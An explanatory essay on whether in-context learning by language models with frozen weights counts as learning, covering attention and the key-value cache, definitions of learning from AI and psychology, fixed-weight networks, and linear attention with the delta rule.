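# Does in-context learning count as learning when a language model's weights are frozen?

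## What happens when a frozen model picks up a task from its prompt?

In-context learning is the name that machine-learning researchers give to a language model's improvement at a task because of material in its prompt, at a time when no training takes place. A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts how the text goes on. In a typical case the user writes out a few worked examples, adds a new input and leaves the answer blank:

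```
p.l!a/n e.t = planet
g/a.r!d e/n = garden
w!i n.t/e!r = winter
b.r/i!d g.e =
```

These pairs follow an artificial rule. Someone has put a random punctuation mark or a space between the letters of a word, and the task is to recover the word. A capable model continues the last line with "bridge", although the prompt never states the rule. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) set puzzles of this kind to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. It solved about 8% of them when given an instruction in plain English and no examples, and about 67% when given a hundred examples in the prompt.

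### Weights, activations and training

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. A GPT-3 token averages about 0.7 words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Each run from input to output is called a forward pass. To write an answer such as "bridge", the model uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs again, until the answer is complete.

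A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how it turns input into output. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Activations are the temporary numbers the model computes from a particular input. A new prompt produces new activations, but the weights stay the same.

Training sets the weights, and it needs a loss, a number that measures how bad the model's predictions are. The usual loss for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Gradient descent lowers this loss in small steps. Write $\theta$ for all the weights together and $L(\theta)$ for the loss on some batch of text. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ lists how fast the loss rises as each weight goes up, so a training step moves every weight a little in the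 opposite direction:

$$
\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})
$$

The small positive number $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Pretraining repeats this step over general text, which for GPT-3 totalled 300 billion tokens, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Fine-tuning takes the pretrained model and runs further steps on new data, often for a single task. Before GPT-3, this was the standard way to make a language model good at a task, and Brown and colleagues report that it typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. To fine-tune a model on the puzzle above, an engineer would compute the loss on pairs such as the ones for "planet" and "garden" and use the formula to change $\theta$. When a user types the prompt instead, the model only runs forward. Its weights are frozen, meaning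 that they don't change while the model is in use.

### How the examples reach the answer

If the weights stay put, the three solved pairs can only affect the fourth line through the activations. The operation that carries their influence is attention, which lies at the core of the transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and most language models since. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer for machine translation. In each layer the model multiplies the activations at every token by three weight matrices and so obtains three vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query of the current token with the keys of the tokens in reach. The better a key matches the query, the more of that token's value goes into the result. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the formula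 is

$$
\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V
$$

Here $QK^T$ holds the dot product of every query with every key, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the products from growing so large that training stalls. The softmax then raises $e$ to each of these scores and divides by its row's total, so each row becomes a set of positive fractions that add up to one.

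Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that the model has reached the last equals sign and that only three tokens are in reach. After scaling, the query scores 2, 1 and 0 against their keys. The softmax converts the scores into fractions of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the output is the corresponding mixture of the three values. If the user now takes the first of the three tokens out of the prompt, the fractions for the other two become 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is a different mixture. The matrices that produce queries, keys and values are the same in both cases. (Researchers often call these fractions "attention weights", which is an unfortunate name in this context, because they are activations and the model computes them afresh for every input.)

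A mask blocks attention to later tokens, so each prediction depends only on the text before it. After attention, a feed-forward network with two weight matrices processes each token's vector separately, in the same way at every position. The line about "planet" can therefore influence what the model writes after the last equals sign only through attention. Each layer runs several attention operations, or heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. A working system stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them.

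### What is left when the prompt is gone

Processing the prompt does not change the model's weights, so the gain in accuracy lasts only while the examples are in the context, which is all the text the model can read when it produces its next token. Without the examples, GPT-3's accuracy falls back to about 8%, and another user who opens an empty conversation gets the same model.

*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) expresses the difference between in-context learning and fine-tuning in symbols. Let $\theta_0$ be the frozen weights, $D$ a set of examples and $Q$ a new question. With $D$ in its context, the model computes a memory $Z$ from $D$, such as the key-value cache, and predicts with $p_{\theta_0}(Q \mid Z)$. Fine-tuning instead uses $D$ to change the weights to $\theta_T(D)$, and the model predicts with $p_{\theta_T(D)}(Q \mid \varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ is an empty context.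 Clearing the context in the first case leaves $p_{\theta_0}(Q \mid \varnothing)$, the same prediction as if the model had not been given $D$. The fine-tuned model's prediction would not change, because its context is already empty.

The same notation covers partial deletion. An experimenter can remove some of the examples, have the model rebuild its memory from the rest, and measure how much worse the predictions get. The model has to rebuild its memory because activations at later tokens already depend on earlier tokens, so deleting the text alone does not remove its influence.

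### Where the term comes from

Brown and colleagues introduced the term "in-context learning" for the inner of two loops, and called the whole arrangement meta-learning. The outer loop is pretraining, in which gradient descent changes the weights over many sequences of text. The inner loop runs inside the forward pass over one sequence. Ordinary text sometimes repeats a small task several times in a row, and a model that can use the earlier instances will predict the later ones better. Brown and colleagues considered an existing label, "zero-shot transfer", ambiguous. It was accurate in that no gradient updates took place, but it suggested that the model was given no examples, when the prompt often contained some.

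The paper compared three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt has only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds a single example, and a few-shot prompt has as many examples as fit in GPT-3's 2,048-token context, typically 10 to 100. The dozens of tests included five word puzzles, each drawn from 10,000 common words. The researchers designed these puzzles to be unlike anything in the training text. GPT-3 scored as follows:

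| Puzzle | Example | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove inserted characters | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.26% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Anagram, first two and last two letters in place | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.91% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
| Letters cycled round | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.66% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Anagram, only first and last letter in place | criroptuon → corruption | 2.28% | 8.62% | 15.1% |
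| Word spelled backwards | stcejbo → objects | 0.09% | 0.48% | 0.44% |

The last row shows that a hundred examples did not help GPT-3 spell words backwards, though this is perhaps the easiest of the five rules to state. So putting examples in a prompt is not always enough to give a model an ability. Larger models tended to gain more from examples, both on these puzzles and on most of the other tests.

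Researchers studied in-context learning before it had that name. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), a review, traces it to work on "fixed-weight learning" by Cotter, Conwell and Younger in the 1990s. In 2001 Hochreiter and colleagues trained a recurrent network, a type that reads its input one step at a time and carries a memory forward, to fit new functions from examples in its input. Other groups did the same with image classification in 2016 and 2018. The review calls it misleading to present in-context learning as a somewhat magical gift of large language models, since researchers can train any sequence model to do it. *Nested Learning* (2025) now uses the term more broadly, for any model's ability to adapt to and learn from a given context, whatever its architecture or training objective.

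### Learning a task or recognising it

Brown and colleagues used the word "learning" but left open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks "from scratch" when it reads a prompt or recognises tasks from pretraining. They described a range of possibilities, from identifying examples that closely resemble training data to acquiring an entirely new skill. They thought GPT-3's position on this range might vary from task to task. The ability to translate must come from pretraining, because a few sentence pairs don't contain enough information to learn a language. They thought the tests with word puzzles and made-up words were the most likely to involve learning something new. In one made-up word test, the prompt defined "to screeg" as swinging a sword at something. GPT-3 produced a sentence that began "We screeghed at each other for several minutes", which puts the invented verb in the past tense with a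 slightly different spelling.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" gives two reasons to think GPT-3 learned the word puzzles from its prompt: the model could rarely solve them from an instruction alone, and such odd tasks are unlikely to occur in the training text, though this could not be confirmed with certainty. The paper also remarks that an instruction without examples can leave even a person unsure what format the answer should have, which weakens the first reason. A model that already had the skill, but could not tell from the instruction that it was wanted, would also score low without examples and much higher with them.

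A check on arithmetic has a similar limit. The researchers searched the training data for 2,000 three-digit additions from their test and found 17. They also searched for 2,000 subtractions and found 2. So GPT-3 had not memorised many of the answers. But its weights could have contained a procedure for adding numbers before it saw the first example in the prompt, and the search could not detect that.

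### How much a prompt can hold

GPT-3's context of 2,048 tokens, which limited it to about a hundred examples, is far smaller than those of current models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a round-up of that month's releases, lists 1.05 million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and one million for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 models. The company Subquadratic claims four million for the model it announced in December in *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026). Anthropic's help page *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text, so a million tokens is about 2,500 pages. If a hundred word puzzles fit into GPT-3's context, a million tokens would hold close to 50,000.

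A session, a stretch of use in which earlier text stays in the context, can continue beyond the context limit. When a conversation on a paid plan nears that limit, Anthropic has Claude summarise the older messages to make room, if the user has code execution switched on. The model then works from the summary in place of those messages, with the same weights as at the start.

### The dispute

One side says that a model learns nothing from its prompt, because nothing in the model changes. GPT-3 scored 8% on the inserted-character puzzle without examples and 67% with them, using the same weights, and it will score 8% again if the examples are removed. On this view, the examples are part of the input, and a system can give different outputs for different inputs without learning anything, as a pocket calculator does.

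For the other side, it is enough that examples in the prompt let the model do something it could not do before. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) classes in-context learning as a learning method, although it trains no parameters, because the model learns an answer from the examples provided. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) go further than Brown and colleagues were willing to. They write that a language model can learn new patterns from examples in its prompt even when those patterns did not occur in training.

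## What counts as learning, and must the parameters change?

Both sides of this dispute can accept the same measurements, because they disagree about what the word "learning" requires. Researchers disagreed about that long before language models existed. *Models of Learning Systems* (1978) described the definitions in its field as "overlapping and sometimes contradictory". Only some current definitions rule out learning with frozen weights.

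### Learning as better performance

According to Scott (1983), in *Learning*, the most widely accepted definition of learning in artificial intelligence in the early 1980s tied it to performance. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, gave that definition in *Why Should Machines Learn?* (1983). He defined learning as adaptive changes in a system, meaning changes that let it do the same task, or others from the same population, "more efficiently and more effectively the next time" (quoted in Doyle (1988), *On Rationality and Learning*). A new word puzzle at the end of a prompt can count as a "next time", and GPT-3 does better at it with examples than without. It is harder to decide whether the system has changed, because the definition doesn't specify whether "the system" means the weights alone or the weights together with the activations.

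Two years earlier, in 1981, Simon and Pat Langley had used a stricter definition of learning, as a process that modifies a system so as to improve its later performance "more or less irreversibly". Deleting the examples from a prompt completely reverses the improvement, so in-context learning fails the 1981 definition even if it meets the 1983 one. *Embracing multiple definitions of learning* (Barron, Hebets and colleagues, 2015) includes the 1981 definition in a table of more than forty from psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and machine learning.

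By the definition in Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning*, also in the table, a program learns from experience $E$ if its performance on a class of tasks $T$, as measured by $P$, improves with $E$. For the puzzle, $T$ is removing inserted characters, $P$ is the percentage of words recovered, and $E$ is the set of solved pairs in the prompt. GPT-3's score rose with the number of pairs, so by Mitchell's definition it learned to remove inserted characters, but it learned almost nothing about spelling words backwards. The definition sets no condition on what happens inside the program or on how long the improvement lasts.

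Leslie Valiant's 1984 definition, known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, demands a guarantee. The learner receives random examples of a task and must, with high probability, end up nearly as accurate as possible on new ones. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, adapted this to a frozen model. Let $\tilde{D}$ be the source of a task's inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$, and let $p$ be a prompt with $k$ example pairs drawn from it. The frozen model $f_\theta$ reads the prompt and a new input, and its answer is the continuation $y'$ that it finds most probable. With $\oplus$ for joining pieces of text, its error rate is

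$$
L = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim \tilde{D}}\left[\,\arg\max_{y'} f_\theta(p \oplus x \oplus y') \neq y\,\right]
$$

The model learns a class of tasks in context if, for every task in the class and for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero,

$$
\Pr\left[\,L - L^{*} \le \varepsilon\,\right] \ge 1-\delta \quad \text{whenever } n > m_1(\varepsilon,\delta) \text{ and } k > m_2(\varepsilon,\delta)
$$

Here $L^{*}$ is the Bayes error rate, the lowest that any predictor could reach on the task, and $n$ is the number of pretraining examples. The functions $m_1$ and $m_2$ give the numbers of examples that suffice. The outer probability is over the random draw of both sets of examples. If $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the model's error rate must be within five percentage points of the best possible rate in at least 99% of draws. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ grow no faster than a polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$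 and $1/\delta$, the model learns the tasks "efficiently".

The same $\theta$ has to serve every task in the class, so the parameters do not change between tasks. Wies and colleagues prove that a frozen model can meet this condition if its pretraining text was a mixture of tasks, the task in the prompt was one of them, and some milder assumptions hold. They also conclude that in this setting the model identifies the task more than it learns it. The two results are compatible, because Valiant's learner also starts with a fixed class of candidate concepts and uses examples to choose one. The condition requires final accuracy, not improvement, so a model that needed no examples would also meet it. Meeting the PAC definition therefore does not show whether a model acquired a rule or already had it. Adrian de Wynter's large 2025 test of in-context learning also starts from PAC learning.

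### Learning in animals

Psychologists had to define learning in animals whose inner workings they could barely observe. *What is learning?* (De Houwer, Barnes-Holmes and Moors, 2013) defines it as a change in an organism's behaviour that results from regularities in its environment. The word "regularities" excludes reactions such as a brief startle at a loud bang, which comes from experience but which few people would call learning. A regularity therefore has to involve more than a single stimulus at a single moment. It can be a repeated stimulus, two stimuli together, or an action and its consequence.

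To show that learning took place, an experimenter must show that the regularity caused the change. Suppose a dog begins to salivate at a light after the light has repeatedly come before food. The repeated food alone might explain this, so the experimenter gives other dogs the same number of lights and meals, unpaired. A similar control for a prompt keeps all the scrambled words and answers but matches them at random. If accuracy drops, the model was using the relation between the words and their answers.

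De Houwer and colleagues do not require the change to be an improvement. If a prompt full of wrong answers made GPT-3 worse at a puzzle, that could count as learning under their definition, though not under Simon's or Mitchell's. They wrote the definition for living organisms, but De Houwer and Sean Hughes have since extended it to systems in general, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*. De Houwer and colleagues left the mechanism out partly because it is hard to verify a change inside an animal when nobody knows exactly what changes. That reason is weaker for language models, because researchers can read out every weight and activation, even if they can't always interpret them.

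Other psychologists do require a lasting change. Gregory Kimble's 1961 definition requires a "more or less permanent change in behaviour" as a result of practice. Michael Domjan's textbook places the change inside the animal, as "an enduring change in the mechanisms of behavior". These conditions exclude temporary changes in behaviour that aren't learning, such as those caused by fatigue, low motivation or a sprained ankle. Yet no definition in the table that Barron and colleagues compiled gives a minimum duration. Papaj and Prokopy, who studied plant-eating insects, even defined learning in 1986 as a reversible change. Three years later they listed among its marks that the change wanes when the experience stops, which fits the effect of a prompt well.

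Barron and colleagues recommend keeping many definitions of learning, since each suits what its users can measure, as long as users say which one they mean. As a common core, they propose that learning is "a structured updating of system properties based on the processing of new information". In their view, this can happen in a brain, a reflex arc or a machine, and altered behaviour is only evidence for it. None of the six machine-learning definitions in their table mentions parameters.

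### Learning as the updating of weights

The strictest view counts only changes to a model's parameters as learning. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in the publication Transformer, describes learning at its core as "the thing that happens when a model updates its weights". The article points out that a user's praise during a chat doesn't change the weights. It compares a deployed model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories, so he tattoos clues on his body and can only check his notes.

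The article is about continual learning, the ability to build up knowledge over time without losing what came before. Requiring the weights to change makes sense for that purpose, because a model that starts every conversation from the same point accumulates nothing from one to the next. But the comparison with *Memento* supports a narrower conclusion than the article's definition, because a man who reads a clue and acts on it for the next ten minutes has found something out, even if he will forget it. The same article says GPT-3 demonstrated that language models can learn through text, without fine-tuning, and only later says that they cannot learn "in the purest sense".

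### Five tests

These definitions rest on five tests in different combinations. The table applies each test to GPT-3 with a hundred inserted-character puzzles in its prompt.

| Test | Result for the prompt | Who requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance improves with experience | Yes, from 8% to 67% | Simon, Mitchell |
| Internal state changes | Yes, in the activations | Simon, Domjan, Barron and colleagues |
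| Parameters change | No | Transformer |
| The change outlasts the input | Only while the context or its cache survives | Langley and Simon, Kimble, Domjan |
| The gain extends to unseen cases | Yes for new words, uncertain for new rules | Valiant, Wies and colleagues |

Requiring a change of internal state excludes little, since even the word "hello" changes a model's activations. Improvement can be measured, and the measurements are clear for four of Brown and colleagues' five word puzzles. Most of the disagreement is about whether the parameters must change and how long a change must last.

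Whether the effect outlasts the input depends on what counts as the input. If it is one solved pair, the effect outlasts it, because the model still uses the keys and values from the line about "planet" several hundred tokens later. If it is the whole context, nothing outlasts it. But once the model has computed the key-value cache, it no longer needs the text of the examples to answer a new question. An operator could delete that text, save the cache to disk and load it a week later, and the model would still solve the puzzle better than it would without the cache. The effect therefore lasts as long as the operator keeps the cache, just as the effect of fine-tuning lasts as long as the operator keeps the fine-tuned weights.

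A case can be unseen because the example is new or because the rule is new. A model that answers "bridge" has done more than look up an answer, because that word was not among the solved pairs, but it may have seen the rule in pretraining. Researchers have more control over this when they choose the pretraining data. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), transformers trained from scratch predicted the values of linear functions they had not seen before about as accurately as the best standard statistical method.

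### Networks that learned with fixed weights

Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved in *Fixed-Weight Networks Can Learn* that a recurrent network with constant weights can approximate the learning algorithms that other networks carry out by changing their weights.

A very small learner shows why this is possible. It predicts $wx$ for an input $x$, and when the correct answer $y$ arrives, it adjusts the number $w$:

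$$
w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\,(y - wx)\,x
$$

Suppose $w$ starts at 0, $\eta$ is 0.5, and the true rule is $y = 3x$. The example $x=1$, $y=3$ moves $w$ to 1.5, and repeating it moves $w$ to 2.25. For $x=2$, an input it has not seen, the learner now predicts 4.5 instead of its initial 0, which is closer to the correct answer of 6. In an ordinary network, $w$ would be a weight. But the update formula stays the same from one example to the next, so a recurrent network can compute it with constant weights and carry $w$ forward as an activation.

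A proof that suitable weights exist does not show how to find them. In *Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent*, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) found them by training recurrent networks on many functions, including quadratic functions of two variables. At each step the network received a new input and the correct answer to the previous one, so it could detect and correct its errors. After training, the researchers kept the weights fixed and gave the network new functions, and its predictions improved as it received more examples.

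*Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It* (2020) separates the variables that learn, $V_L$, from the variables that hold the learning algorithm, $V_M$. In ordinary training, the weights are $V_L$, and an engineer writes the learning algorithm into the program. In a network like Hochreiter's, the activations are $V_L$ and the weights are $V_M$. According to the paper, a simple, general algorithm is easier to obtain when $V_L$ is much larger than $V_M$. This is presumably because a small $V_M$ cannot hold a separate solution to every training task.

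GPT-3, by contrast, has far more weights than numbers stored for its context. For each token, each of its 96 layers stores a key and a value of 12,288 numbers each. A full context takes about 4.8 billion numbers, under 3% of the model's 175 billion weights. With so many weights, GPT-3 has plenty of room for ready-made solutions, which is one reason not to assume that it works like the small learner above. With a million tokens in context, a network of the same dimensions would store about 2.4 trillion numbers.

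Neuroscientists have considered the same arrangement in brains. Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System*, proposed that dopamine slowly adjusts the connections of a network centred on the prefrontal cortex over many related tasks, and that the network's activity then carries out a second, faster learning procedure. One of their simulations reproduced an experiment in which the psychologist Harry Harlow showed monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food, several times before moving on to a new pair. Practised monkeys had to guess the first time they saw a pair, but they usually chose correctly from the second time on. After training, the artificial network did the same in a test with its weights frozen.

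Psychologists count what the monkeys did with each new pair as learning. If Wang and colleagues are right, some of it happens without connections changing during the task, and a definition that requires such changes would exclude a textbook example of learning. But a simulation can show only that this mechanism would produce the behaviour, not that the monkeys' synapses stayed constant.

Researchers on fixed-weight networks did not settle on a name for the ability either. Between them, *Dynamical learning of dynamics* (2019) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) cite "Fixed-weight on-line learning" (1999), by Younger, Conwell and Cotter, and a 2002 overview by Prokhorov and colleagues, who preferred the term "adaptive behavior". In 2004 Santiago proposed reformulating such networks as "context discerning multifunction networks". That label suggests that the network already has several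 functions and uses the context to select one, which is close to what Wies and colleagues later concluded about language models.

### Is a frozen model just a fixed function?

A language model with frozen weights is a fixed function, which is the basis for comparing it to a pocket calculator. The same text always produces the same probabilities, apart from small rounding differences. A hundred examples in the prompt do not change the function, so by this argument there is nothing that could have learned.

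The difficulty is that the argument applies equally to training. Write $s_t$ for the state of a learner after $t$ examples, $U$ for the procedure that updates the state, and $R$ for the procedure that answers a question $q$:

$$
s_{t+1} = U(s_t, x_{t+1}), \qquad \text{answer} = R(s_t, q)
$$

In fine-tuning, $s$ is the weights and $U$ is a gradient step. In in-context learning, $s$ is the key-value cache, $x_{t+1}$ is the next piece of text, and $U$ is the forward pass that extends the cache. Substituting the first equation into itself again and again removes the intermediate states and leaves

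$$
\text{answer} = F(s_0, x_1, \dots, x_t, q)
$$

The function $F$ is fixed in both cases. A training program given the same starting weights, data and random seed returns the same trained model every time, and running it does not change its code. If being a fixed function of the input ruled out learning, gradient descent would not count as learning either.

Dietterich, in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, defines a system as everything inside a given boundary and the environment as everything outside it. If the boundary encloses only the weights, fine-tuning changes the system but a prompt does not. If it also includes the cache, both change the system. A boundary around the entire training program, with its data as input, encloses a fixed function. People say that a network learned during training because they are thinking of the network, not the program that trained it.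 Any learner has some fixed part, which Doyle calls an agent's "constitution or architecture" and which determines the states and changes through which learning takes place.

A defender of the strict view can answer that the weights are the natural boundary of a language model, because they are what a company trains, copies and releases, and all users share them. That is a good reason to say that GPT-3, the product, learned nothing from one user's prompt. But the running system in that user's session may still have learned something, because it includes a cache that no other user has. Lawmakers who regulate systems that learn or adapt face the same choice between the weights and the running system.

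### Does this make learning too cheap?

If any memory can count as part of a system, many simple devices seem to learn. Dietterich accepts this for databases. His example is Prolog, a programming language that stores facts and rules and draws conclusions from them. He enters the statements that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man. When he asks whether Homer is mortal, Prolog answers "no", which here means that the answer is unknown. After he adds that Homer is a man, it answers "yes". By Dietterich's definition it has learned something, although he admits that people don't usually call databases learning systems.

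He says stronger learners differ from them by making what he calls an inductive leap, a conclusion that goes beyond what the input implies. His example is ID3, a program that sorts objects into classes. Given a small red square labeled "pretty" and a large black square labeled "ugly", it concludes that red things are pretty and black things are ugly. A rule based on size would fit the two examples equally well, so they don't imply the rule ID3 chose, whereas Homer's mortality follows from what Prolog already holds.

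This stricter version of the test on unseen cases excludes databases and lookup tables. GPT-3 passes it on word puzzles, because no finite list of solved pairs logically implies the rule for the next one. A pocket calculator fails the earlier test of improvement with experience, because it multiplies 7 by 8 no better after a thousand other multiplications. De Houwer and colleagues require that a regularity cause the change, which excludes both the startled animal and a model that only answers the question it is given.

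Requiring changed parameters would exclude the calculator as well, but it would also admit cases that are not learning. Scott objected to Simon's definition by pointing out that a new razor blade makes him shave better, yet nobody would call changing the blade learning. Overwriting a model's weights with those of a better model is much the same. Every parameter may change, and the improvement lasts and extends to unseen cases, but the first model has learned nothing from experience. Scott proposed instead that a system learns when it builds a representation of its past interactions that it can itself retrieve and interpret. The key-value cache fits this description closely, since the model computes it from the text it has read and retrieves from it through attention. *Nested Learning* similarly treats in-context learning as a form of associative memory.

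Of these safeguards, only the ones on parameters and duration exclude a model that already had the skill and needed the examples just to identify what the user wanted. Its performance improves, a regularity in the examples causes the improvement, and the gain extends to new words. The model has learned which task to do, in the everyday sense in which a person learns a fact, but not how to do it. Telling the two apart requires evidence about what the model could do before it read the examples.

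## What changes inside the model while it reads?

A frozen model adds to its memory with every token it reads. An ordinary transformer keeps this memory in the key-value cache, a list that grows with the text. Several models released in 2025 and 2026 replace most of the list with matrices of fixed size. The model updates these matrices as it reads, and they act on later text as weight matrices would, so the meaning of "frozen weights" is less obvious for such a model.

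### The key-value cache, token by token

For token number $t$, with activations $x_t$, an attention head computes its key, value and query with three frozen matrices:

$$
k_t = W_K x_t, \qquad v_t = W_V x_t, \qquad q_t = W_Q x_t
$$

The head then adds the key and the value to the end of its two lists, written here as matrices with one column per token:

$$
K_t = [K_{t-1},\, k_t], \qquad V_t = [V_{t-1},\, v_t]
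$$

The program can discard the query once the head has used it to read from these lists, but it keeps the key and the value for processing every later token. The model also adds entries for the words it generates, so its earlier output influences later output in the same way as the user's text.

The cache grows by the same amount with every token, and each token needs one more comparison per head than the token before it. Over 2,048 tokens, a head makes about 2.1 million comparisons, and over a million tokens, about 500 billion. This growth is a large part of why models have a context limit and researchers look for other kinds of memory.

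An entry can sit in the cache without having much effect. The softmax fractions must add up to one even when nothing in the cache is relevant to a head, and many heads put the surplus on the first token of the text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, describes a case in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention. Adding a gate that lets each head reduce its own output cut this to 4.8%.

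Clearing the cache returns the model to its state before the session. If an operator copies the cache first, the copy contains everything the session has added. A company could have a model read a long manual once and let a hundred users continue from separate copies, which would then diverge. Companies already sell the reuse of stored state. Moonshot AI charges $3.00 per million input tokens for its Kimi K3 model, but $0.30 if its servers still hold the state for that text (Kimi, 2026). It reports a cache hit rate above 90% in coding work.

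The cache grows with every token, but its existing entries don't change. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) describes a standard transformer as storing "immutable pairs" of keys and values. Suppose a prompt gives the day of a meeting as Tuesday and, 500 tokens later, corrects it to Thursday. The entries for "Tuesday" remain unchanged, so the model gives the right day only if later tokens attend more to the correction than to the mistake.

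### How reading can build a weight matrix

The cache has to keep every key separately because the softmax needs every score separately. If an engineer removes the softmax, the formula for attention allows a shortcut. The head's output $y_t$ becomes a plain product of matrices, and matrix products can be regrouped:

$$
y_t = V_t\left(K_t^{T} q_t\right) = \left(V_t K_t^{T}\right) q_t = \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{t} v_j k_j^{T}\Big)\, q_t = S_t\, q_t
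$$

Each term $v_j k_j^T$ is an outer product, a table that holds every entry of the value multiplied by every entry of the key. The matrix $S_t$ is the sum of these tables. The head can update it as it goes along and forget the individual tokens:

$$
S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{T}
$$

This is linear attention, and its memory, $S$, stays the same size however many tokens the model reads. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, $S$ holds 16,384 numbers, as many as an ordinary cache stores for 64 tokens.

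$S_t$ acts on the query as $W_Q$ acts on $x_t$, by multiplying a vector of activations to give a new vector. Gradient descent produced $W_Q$ before the model was released, whereas the model computes $S_t$ from the prompt as it reads. Researchers call a matrix like $S_t$ fast weights, and the trained matrices that write to it slow weights.

Schlag and colleagues credit the idea to papers that their co-author Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991 and 1992. In these, a slow network reads a stream of input and adds outer products to the weight matrix of a second, fast network. Others had already combined fast and slow weights, including Christoph von der Malsburg in 1981 and Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut in 1987. But according to Schlag and colleagues, no network before 1991 had learned by gradient descent how to compute the changes to fast weights. Their own paper showed that linear attention,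 which other researchers had since developed to save computing time, is the same mechanism apart from a normalising step.

The recurrent networks that Hochreiter and colleagues trained in 2001 also carried a memory forward, but it was a vector that the networks' fixed weights acted on. In linear attention, the memory is a matrix that acts on other activations, so *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* interprets it as both short-term memory and synaptic weights that change as the network reads.

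A matrix of fixed size can hold only a limited number of key-value pairs. If all keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, each key recovers its own value exactly. But at most 128 vectors of 128 numbers can all be at right angles, so any pairs beyond that number must cause interference. For example, if the key $(1, 0)$ has the value 3 and the overlapping key $(0.6, 0.8)$ has the value 5, adding the outer products gives $S = (6, 4)$, and a query with the first key returns 6 instead of 3.

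The least-squares solution, the matrix $(3, 4)$, would have recovered both values. Ordinary linear regression finds it by correcting for the overlap between keys. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, derives linear attention from this solution by leaving out the correction. Linear attention therefore approximates regression, and the approximation is exact only if the keys do not overlap.

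### Writing only the difference

To reduce the interference, Schlag and colleagues replaced the additive update with the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had introduced in 1960 for training simple networks. Before it writes, the head looks up what the matrix already returns for the new key, which is $S_{t-1}k_t$. It then writes only the difference between the new value and the old one:

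$$
S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{T}
$$

The number $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the difference to write, and the model computes it from the current token with another trained matrix.

This update is a step of gradient descent. Let the loss be half the squared error the head makes when it recalls $v$ from $k$:

$$
L(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert Sk - v\rVert^2, \qquad \nabla L(S) = (Sk - v)\,k^{T}
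$$

A training step with learning rate $\beta$ subtracts $\beta \nabla L(S)$ from $S$, which gives $S + \beta(v - Sk)k^T$, the delta rule. Replacing $S$ with $w$, $k$ with $x$ and $v$ with $y$ gives the update formula of the one-number learner described earlier, which a recurrent network can run with constant weights. Engineers built the formula into this layer, so it remains open whether an ordinary transformer can arrive at something similar through training alone.

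Suppose a text pairs a key of length one with the value 3 and later pairs the same key with the value 5, as the meeting prompt did with its two days. The table shows what that key returns afterwards. It includes softmax attention, which weights entries with equal keys equally and so returns the average of the two values.

| Memory | After 3 | After 5 | After 5 again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive rule | 3 | 8 | 13 |
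| Delta rule, $\beta = 1$ | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Delta rule, $\beta = 0.5$ | 1.5 | 3.25 | 4.13 |
| Softmax attention | 3 | 4 | 4.33 |

The additive rule returns 8, a value that never appeared in the text. The delta rule with $\beta = 1$ replaces 3 with 5 and then leaves the entry unchanged. In a real transformer, the two keys would differ somewhat because they also carry information about position and context, so softmax attention can give the later value more weight.

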